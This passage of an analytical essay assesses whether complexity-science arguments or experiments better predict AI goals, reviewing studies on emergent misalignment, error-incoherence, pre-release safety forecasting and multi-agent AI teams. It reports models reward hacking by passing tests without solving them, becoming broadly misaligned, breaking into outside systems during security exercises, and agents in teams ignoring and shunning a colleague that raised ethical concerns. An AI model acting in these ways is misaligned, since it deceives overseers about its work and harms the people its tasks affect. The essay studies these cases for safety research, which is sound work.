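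Even a perfect measure of similarity could not reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be. Training on honesty, for example, might affect humility more than training on humility affects honesty. Liu and colleagues calculated that this limits any such measure to about 0.89. Squaring the correlations shows that the activations account for roughly 20% of the variation in rank, against a ceiling of about 79%.

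The result for written descriptions should worry developers, who use them to state what they want. Knowing what a value means in English is almost no help in predicting what else will change when a model learns it. But activations contain some of the missing information, and developers can read them before training. The pattern of similarities also varied little across the four models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so results from one model may help with another. All four had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it is uncertain whether the pattern holds in much larger models.

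### Do failures show a goal?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mature AI will steer consistently towards something its developers did not intend. A model could also fail inconsistently, making different mistakes at different times, in which case there would be no wrong goal to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common.

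They ran each model many times on the same task and split its average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the task is to order 10 chairs, and three models each try it four times:

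| Model | Chairs ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 16, 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 5, 5, 17, 17 | 1 | 36 | 37 | 97% |
| C | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Model A always orders too many, as if it wanted extra chairs. Model B's average is nearly right, but no single order is.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, using science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Across all the tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This is the study's most robust finding.

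The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

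Hägele and colleagues suggested from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a LessWrong user, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that their definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. For example, all of Model C's error comes from variance, so it counts as completely incoherent under their definition, even though it is by far the best of the three at producing what it was asked for. A very capable AI could make tiny random errors and still pursue a bad goal effectively.

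RobertM also thought that the original abstract emphasised the few cases in which larger models were less consistent, and that the experiments could not support conclusions about superintelligence. An AI hiding its goals might look friendly and a little erratic while anyone was measuring it.

One of the researchers agreed with some of these points, replying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The revised versions use the narrower term "error-incoherence", and the summary by Hägele and colleagues now describes its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". But the paper's abstract still predicts that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

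A commenter on RobertM's post defended the study's relevance. If an AI is very good at achieving things but has the wrong goal, its failures should usually look alike, because it will keep choosing what serves that goal. Highly variable failures are therefore some evidence against such a goal. This is a fair point, but only if the goal would affect the model's answers on the tests. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but probably because it doesn't know the chemistry, not because it has the wrong goal.

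Difficulty could also explain why long reasoning and scattered errors go together, since harder questions take longer and produce more mistakes. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, although about equally accurate. This is evidence against the difficulty explanation, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it.

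Hägele and colleagues also argue from theory, using an idea close to complexity science. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step under fixed rules, and systems that consistently pursue a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all dynamical systems. RobertM quotes Claude's reply that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training reliably produces them. Hägele and colleagues make the same mistake as people who use counting arguments about AI goals, but reach a reassuring conclusion.

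### Reinforcement learning and frontier models

In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on written examples, but developers also train their strongest models with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment when they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer, they concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to reach through training.

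Real training is more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident, as when a model finds a way to pass a programming test without solving the problem. Anthropic had reported that models which learned this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, in its own training environments became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models often learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed varied widely across models and tests, so knowing that a model had learned to cheat was not enough to predict how it would behave elsewhere.

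OpenAI has tested forecasts of misbehaviour on models it was about to release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply from each, and had the new model write one instead. They used the rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies as a forecast of its rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at how the released model had behaved.

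Across several releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, on the kinds of misbehaviour that both covered. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The high correlation is therefore less impressive than it looks, since common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times as frequent as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, which engineers may be able to reduce.

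These forecasts also start from a finished model, so they do not show that anyone could have predicted its behaviour from the training data. They are still useful, because a developer who finds a problem at that stage can delay the release. But testing a finished model can miss serious problems. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-release tests had not predicted several incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. It found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned task.

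The arguments about alien goals concern AI systems much more capable than any in these experiments. Chen and colleagues tested their method on stronger models than those they had built it with, but the strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were well behind the frontier by September 2026. Those models were also weaker than the ones making the forecasts, whereas people predicting a superintelligence would have to rely on forecasters weaker than it.

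## The argument that aligned systems can form a misaligned society

Most experiments on alignment test one model at a time. In November 2026, Großmann argued that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, so a society of people and well-aligned AI systems could still do serious harm. This argument would hold even if developers could predict exactly what each model would pursue.

Großmann is concerned with feedback, thresholds and interaction. A hacking group might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software unless an AI model explains the software and helps the group read its logs. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible.

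An example from game theory shows that the claim is right in principle. Suppose ten fishing companies each have an AI agent that faithfully pursues its owner's profit. Sending out one more boat earns the owner \$10,000 but costs each of the other nine companies \$2,000 in lost catch. Every agent sends the boat, so each company gains \$10,000 and loses \$18,000, even though no agent has disobeyed or misunderstood its owner. Agents that pursued the ten companies' combined profit would not have sent the extra boats, so the outcome depends heavily on whom the agents are aligned with.

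### Earlier versions

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) had already treated AI models and their surroundings as complex systems. They warned that a defect in one widely used model could cause failures in many places at once, and that models trained on the output of earlier models could compound the earlier models' errors. They advised governments to act early and on a large enough scale, without waiting for complete evidence, and to keep adapting the rules.

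The case for acting early is that some harms multiply. If a harm doubles every week, a five-week delay makes it 32 times as large, while the burden of a precaution may grow only in proportion to how long it is in force. Kolt and colleagues compare this with closing borders at the start of a pandemic. The reasoning is sound for harms that multiply, but we can't identify those harms just by calling AI a complex system. Kolt and colleagues leave that to be worked out for specific settings, based partly on how closely an AI system is connected to others.

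AI Safety Book, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, similarly calls AI safety a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort and has no final solution. Writers who take this view often borrow rules of thumb about large organisations. In 2022, AI safety researchers were already applying the rule that when an organisation divides a goal among its departments, each department puts its own part first.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI systems disrupt the food supply.

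### A feedback loop in policing

Großmann's example of feedback comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which studies programs that send officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. The officers record the crimes they find, and the programs use those records to decide where to send officers next.

Ensign and colleagues represent the records as coloured balls in an urn, one colour for each area. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends officers to that area and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

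Suppose areas A and B start with 50 balls each, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If visits matched the crime rates, B would get 11 of every 21, or 52.4%. In the first 1,000 days, officers visit each area about 500 times and find about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. B now has 105 of the 205 balls and gets 51.2% of the visits. In the next 1,000 days, officers find about 49 crimes in A and 56 in B. B's share of the new records is 53.6%, higher than its 52.4% share of crime, because the records reflect where the officers went as well as how much crime there was, and adding these records increases B's share of visits again.

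Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the visits. With these numbers, though, and ignoring chance, it would take nearly 4,000 years of daily visits before B got even two-thirds of them.

The loop runs much faster when officers find more crimes or the program discards old records. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues used rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day for two areas and gave each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of visits rose towards 100%, although it should have been 56.7% to match the area's share of incidents.

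Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents can report them whether or not officers are nearby. If these reports count as much as the officers' own finds, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the visits, close to the correct figure. Ensign and colleagues also found a correction for the officers' finds. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the program should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those in the other. In simulations, patrols then approached the correct split. This assumes that officers record crime accurately wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

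The example shows how feedback can turn a small difference into a large one, but it is weak evidence for Großmann's claim because it involves a single system that failed at its own task. The program failed to match patrols to crime because its sample was biased.

### Teams that do better business and worse ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed one another to produce a business proposal. These scenarios came from US enforcement actions against companies, including one over discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to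 attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The software's ethics scores depended on how many false articles it recommended or sepsis cases it missed. All scores ran from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average team's score minus the average single agent's.

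| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, newer Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused to write proposals more often than teams did, and refusals received perfect ethics scores. But excluding refusals only reduced the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also gave the teams lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

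The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, as we would expect from the rule about departments. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored it and stopped emailing that agent.

The gap varies by model and task, however. With Opus 4.5 it nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. Shen and colleagues also found little or no gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, although GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone.

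### Groups that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents running the same model, each holding one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others supported and said which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs.

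Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own leaning. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside magnetic field. If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports the second.

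A group can therefore stay stuck on the opinion its members lean against. The theory says this can happen when $\beta$ is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is smaller than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta} - \tfrac1\beta\,\text{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is 2, the limit is 0.27, so a leaning of 0.1 is too weak for the group to recover. De Marzo and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $h$ from the agents' answers and compared the theory with simulations that began with 95% of agents on the wrong side. The theory distinguished the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

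The theory also predicted roughly how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, were needed to tip a group. On a question about gender, adding 35 stubborn agents to one group of 50 changed its opinion, and the change lasted after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 did not produce a lasting change.

These are good predictions, but "aligned" here means only that a group holds the opinion it would reach from an even start, and switching from cats to dogs does not make a group dangerous. In addition, the groups settled on the other opinion only when the researchers gave it a majority at the start or added stubborn agents.

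### The order in which agents speak

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 5,760 invented loan applications to four agents in turn: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent saw the earlier agents' answers, and the last one made the decision. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the approval rate ranged from 36% to 95% across the 24 possible orders. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 72% to 93%. Changing the order also changes which agent makes the final decision, so these ranges don't measure only the influence of the agent that goes first.

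Order stopped mattering when the four agents answered separately and a judge combined their answers. But the small model then approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The larger model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact, not on model size. But their results suggest both matter, since the larger model reduced the effect of order by almost two-thirds and avoided approving nearly everyone. Shen and colleagues tested 90 differently organised teams and found that structure had little effect on the gap between teams and single agents.

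### Insufficient or impossible?

Großmann acknowledges that none of these experiments shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. An agent that drops an ethical concern because other agents ignore the concern arguably has a fault of its own that testing it alone would miss. The results with Opus 4.5 partly support this explanation. This newer model nearly closed the gap on two kinds of task, but the gap in news recommendations remained.

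The experiments show at most that aligning each system is not enough. They do not show that a safe society of AI systems is impossible, and Großmann still considers alignment an important way to control risk. Developers can also test whole groups before using them. Großmann replies that this only moves the problem up a level, because the group will then interact with people, institutions and other groups. This is also true of hospitals and banks, and societies regulate them without proving that they will never do harm.

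The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that people and institutions will continue to shape its effects. In the fishing example, a government could set quotas. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but points out that they also change in response to AI, and that many rely on troublemaking being hard work. A planning office that can handle a few hundred objections a year could not cope if AI let anyone file thousands with almost no effort. They therefore disagree largely about whether institutions can adapt quickly enough, and we cannot use the general properties of complex systems to work out how fast a planning office can change its rules.

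### What complexity science added

Economists and game theorists had already described most of these effects. Bajaj and colleagues credit economists with the theory of information cascades, published in 1992. Suppose people guess between two options one after another, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. One time in nine, the first two people both have misleading evidence and guess wrong. The third person should then copy them even if their own evidence points the other way, and so should everyone after that. The theory implies that the order of guesses affects the outcome, that early mistakes persist, and that having people vote separately prevents the cascade. Bajaj and colleagues found the same pattern in AI agents.

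Analyzing the policing loop did not require complexity science either. Ensign and colleagues note that game theorists had used urn models since 1998 to describe how players learn, and that their own correction for the loop is a variant of a survey method from 1952.

Game theory can also show when conformity helps. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) simulates agents that learn from rewards as they exchange opinions. Conformity made the agents more accurate in a small network modelled on hunter-gatherers but less accurate in larger social media networks. So knowing that agents conform is not enough to predict whether a group will go wrong.

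The magnet formula is the strongest candidate for a contribution from complexity science. Game theory also predicts that a group of conformists can settle on either opinion, and in 2001 the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf published an equation of the same form for people who like to agree with others. But statistical physicists had long used the same mathematics, so they deserve some of the credit.

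De Marzo and colleagues predicted what groups of agents would do by measuring how single agents respond to a crowd, even though they introduce their work by saying that interactions produce collective behaviour that "cannot be predicted from individual behavior alone". A developer could run much the same test before putting any group together, by showing one agent a made-up list of other agents' opinions.

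## Weighing complexity arguments against proofs and experiments

Some claims about complex systems have fared much better than others. The table shows whether each claim named a measurable quantity, whether anyone checked its mechanism in the system concerned, and whether it passed an out-of-sample test.

| Claim | Measurable quantity? | Mechanism checked? | Out-of-sample test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
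| Most large networks are scale-free | Yes | In a few, such as citation networks | Mostly failed | Broido and Clauset found few strong cases |
| Evolution favours the edge of chaos | Yes | Yes, and it did not hold up | Failed | Mitchell and colleagues got a different result |
| Cell types grow as the square root of gene number | Yes | No | Failed | Wrong, and the revised version fits poorly |
| Starting weights limit how deep a trainable network can be | Yes | Yes | Passed | Holds for simple designs |
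| Criticality makes single earthquakes unpredictable | No | No | No clear test | Predictions do fail, perhaps for other reasons |
| Small errors limit daily weather forecasts to about two weeks | Yes | Mostly in simulations | Not refuted | Roughly holds, though estimates have risen |
| British output would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter of 2020 than in the last quarter of 2019 | Yes | Partly | Passed once | Pichler and colleagues missed by 0.6 points |
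| Technology costs fall at a steady rate | Yes | No | Passed | Holds for technologies that improve |
| A formula can date the end of a financial bubble | Yes, but success was undefined | No | Mixed | Unproven, with clear failures |
| Instability would grow in the 2010s | No | Partly | Right direction | Weak support |
| Food prices above a threshold set off unrest | Yes | No | No proper test | Open, though a related price forecast failed |
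| A language model's loss falls as a power law | Yes | No agreed cause | Passed | Holds while methods stay similar |
| Nobody can predict new abilities from smaller models | Yes | Partly | Mixed | Lourie and colleagues found smooth trends in 39% of tasks |
| Advanced AI will have unpredictable, harmful goals | No | No | None yet | Open |

The table lists some of the best-documented cases, so it doesn't show how often complexity science succeeds. AI researchers also did much of the work on neural networks, and it is debatable how much credit complexity science deserves for it.

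A claim about a specific quantity can still be false. Kauffman's square-root law for cell types was wrong, but it was precise enough for other researchers to discover the mistake. By contrast, another twenty years of failed earthquake predictions would not show whether criticality was the cause.

People can also forecast well without knowing the mechanism, as they do with technology costs. Knowing the mechanism matters more when someone applies a claim to a new kind of system. Albert, Jeong and Barabási were right about their simulated networks but wrong about the Internet. The argument about advanced AI relies on a similar extrapolation, since nobody can yet check it on the systems it describes.

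### Degrees of predictability

Several of these disputes lasted longer than necessary because people treated predictability as all or nothing. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, propose measuring it. A fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty per toss. A coin that lands heads a quarter of the time carries about 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than the fair coin, so by their measure its predictability is 0.19 bits. For earthquakes, they compare the real process with a completely random one with the same average rate.

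On this measure, earthquakes are partly predictable, mainly because they cluster in time and space. Their magnitudes are much harder to predict. Zhuang and Sornette conclude that data on earlier earthquakes are unlikely to be of much practical help in predicting the size of the next one, beyond what the Gutenberg–Richter law already gives.

*Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity* (2008) reports that most of the researchers who had called earthquake prediction impossible came to accept "some degree of predictability". Their position changed less than this suggests, because they had endorsed long-term statistical estimates from the start. An equivalent question for AI would be how much reading the training data reduces a developer's uncertainty about a model's failures.

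### How far an argument should move a probability

A persuasive argument is a piece of evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often people meet such an argument when the conclusion is true than when it is false. This ratio is the Bayes factor:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)},$$

where $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the evidence. To use it, a reader turns the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, and turns the result back into a probability.

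As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts at even odds on $H$, the claim that nobody can usefully forecast the goals of advanced AI, then reads a complexity argument for $H$ and finds it persuasive. Suppose people find such arguments persuasive in 90% of cases where the conclusion is true and in 60% of cases where it is false. The Bayes factor is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the probability of $H$ rises from 50% to 60%.

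Next, researchers run an experiment and correctly forecast what some models learn from training. Suppose this result had a 60% chance if the goals of advanced AI can be forecast and a 20% chance if they cannot. The result is three times as likely if $H$ is false, so the odds of $H$ fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and its probability falls to 33%.

The most important number is the 60%, the rate at which such arguments persuade people of false conclusions. If it were 10%, the argument would have a Bayes factor of 9 and would raise the probability to 90%, and the experiment would then lower it only to 75%. The table's cases were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to calculate the true rate, but enough of them are persuasive mistakes that 10% seems too low.

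Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* warns against judging evidence by the factor by which it multiplies a reader's probability, because that factor also depends on the reader's starting probability. In the original example, someone who began at 10% would end at about 5%, and someone who began at 90% would end at about 82%. They could agree completely about the strength of the evidence even though they would still disagree about AI.

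Adding more arguments of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Five independent arguments with a Bayes factor of 1.5 each would raise a probability from 50% to 88%. But if all five rely on the same comparison with the weather, a reader who found one persuasive would probably find the others persuasive too, whether or not the conclusion was true, so the last four would add very little.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

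Some arguments end with a probability of their own, and readers then have to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out a rule for this while examining fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

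Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist who had studied collider safety spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, but no single argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

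Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety analysis. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural particle collisions are harmless, but even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive would be on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

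The rule also lowers very high estimates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an argument would make harmful goals 99% likely if it were sound. If it has a 40% chance of being sound, and harmful goals are otherwise 10% likely, the total is

$$0.99 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.456,$$

or about 46%. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% for spontaneous scheming moves the other way. Allowing a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and a 10% chance of scheming if it is, raises the figure to about 1.1%.

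These results depend heavily on the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part to estimate. People also tend to forget this probability when they refute an argument, as if refuting it reduced the probability of disaster to zero.

Applying this rule on top of the Bayes factor in the earlier example would count the same doubt twice, because the 60% figure already covers arguments that persuade people despite being flawed.

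### Scrutinising proofs and experiments

Ord and colleagues treat the chance that an argument is sound as the product of three probabilities: that the background theory is adequate, that the model fits the case, and that the calculations are right. For a theorem about computer programs, the theory and the calculations are about as reliable as anything people know, so nearly all the doubt is about whether the model fits. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed a superintelligence that can run every possible program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. If there were a 20% chance that a real system fitted that description, the argument would be at most 20% likely to be sound, however often the proof was checked.

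Worst-case results have a further weakness as evidence about particular models. Rice's theorem is true whether or not developers can forecast the goals of the systems they build, so its Bayes factor is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate of whether they can. It would matter a great deal to someone who claimed to have a method that works on every program.

Experiments have the opposite problem, because they measure real models but perhaps not the right ones. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the experiment in the worked example is relevant to advanced AI, and that if it isn't, it had a 40% chance of success whether or not goals can be forecast. The probability of success is then 50% if goals can be forecast and 30% if they cannot. The Bayes factor falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the final probability that goals cannot be forecast is 47% instead of 33%, so doubt about relevance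 removes about half of the experiment's effect.

To reduce this doubt, Chen and colleagues redrew the split between the models and datasets used to build their forecaster and those used to test it, and the forecaster did about equally well. But its accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 training cases, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much. They also did not test it on reinforcement learning.

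Another experiment shows how a forecasting rule can fail in new conditions. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and forecast when each would learn to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in its text. A component that attends to the previous token forms before this ability does. The models formed the component in almost exactly the same order as they later gained the ability, and the warning typically came about 15% of a training run ahead.

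Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using an artificial language in which looking back one token is useful on its own. In ten runs where the model could not gain the ability, the rule gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule, which also required other parts of the mechanism, gave none. This is strong evidence that sudden changes can be forecast when researchers know what comes before them. Nobody has yet identified such a precursor for the goals of an advanced AI.

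### The case for more weight

Researchers cannot test systems much stronger than any that exist, so a general argument with a Bayes factor of 1.5 may be among the best evidence available about them. It deserves some weight even though better evidence exists about weaker models.

Researchers can also use complexity science to identify possible problems to test for, such as the shared defects and the feedback between models that Kolt and colleagues warned about. This is valuable even if the general theory never predicts anything, because researchers can test for each problem directly.

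### The case for less weight

Complexity arguments are easy to produce, since almost anything important has many interacting parts. A commenter on *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI*, a dialogue between Habryka and Ammann, complained that a textbook definition of a complex system could describe anything. An argument that could be made just as persuasively about any system, predictable or not, has a Bayes factor close to 1.

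Arguments from complexity science are hard to refute. A defender can attribute a failed forecast to complexity, and can answer a successful one by saying that the system was not complex enough or that the forecast missed the details that matter. The defender may sometimes be right, but has to say beforehand which successful forecasts would count against the argument.

Another commenter on the dialogue proposed comparing methods fairly by giving them the same problem, running them in the same computing environment, and deciding in advance what would make one answer better than another. For AI, Chen and colleagues' collection of forecasting questions could be used for such a test. Complexity scientists could enter a forecaster and see whether it beats a simple statistical formula.

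The case for giving complexity arguments less weight is stronger where proofs or experiments can test their claims. The arguments deserve relatively more weight on questions that can't be tested this way, but mostly as reasons to be unsure.

### Caution without confidence in disaster

Someone can think that the goals of advanced AI are unpredictable, and favour precautions for that reason, without thinking that disaster is likely. Similarly, an engineer who cannot predict the largest flood of the next century has a good reason to build a higher dam, even without predicting that a lower one would burst.

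Confidence that advanced AI will lead to disaster needs further support, because it is a prediction about the AI's goals. Someone with no idea what an advanced AI would want could not be 99% sure that it would want something terrible.

Justifying a precaution takes much less knowledge. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units, and a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the risk. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 2.5 units if the risk is 5%, and by 25 units if the risk is 50%. Both reductions exceed its cost, so people whose risk estimates differ tenfold can still agree to take it.

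*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this way of acting on rough probabilities. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make it unsafe to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They had no large statistical trials to support the warning, but NASA had to decide anyway, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch. Decision-makers cannot avoid relying on imprecise and disputed estimates when doing nothing is one of the options.

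The obvious objection is that this reasoning could rule out almost anything, because even a minute probability of a bad enough disaster seems to outweigh every benefit. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many published estimates, but estimates that rest on the same argument are not independent evidence, and they deserve less weight because the argument may be flawed.

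Ord and colleagues have a better answer. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. A precaution therefore needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen and why the precaution would make it less likely. Experiments on emergent misalignment provide part of that account for AI, because they show that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody requested.

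More expensive precautions need better evidence. If the precaution in the example cost 10 units instead of 1, it would be worth taking only if the risk were above 20%, and people would have to settle much more disagreement first. Großmann recommends continuous monitoring, clear responsibility for what AI agents do, and plans for developers and institutions to respond together when something goes wrong. Most of these measures would be useful across a wide range of risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. A halt would cost far more, so its supporters need evidence about how likely and severe the disaster would be and whether a halt would prevent it.
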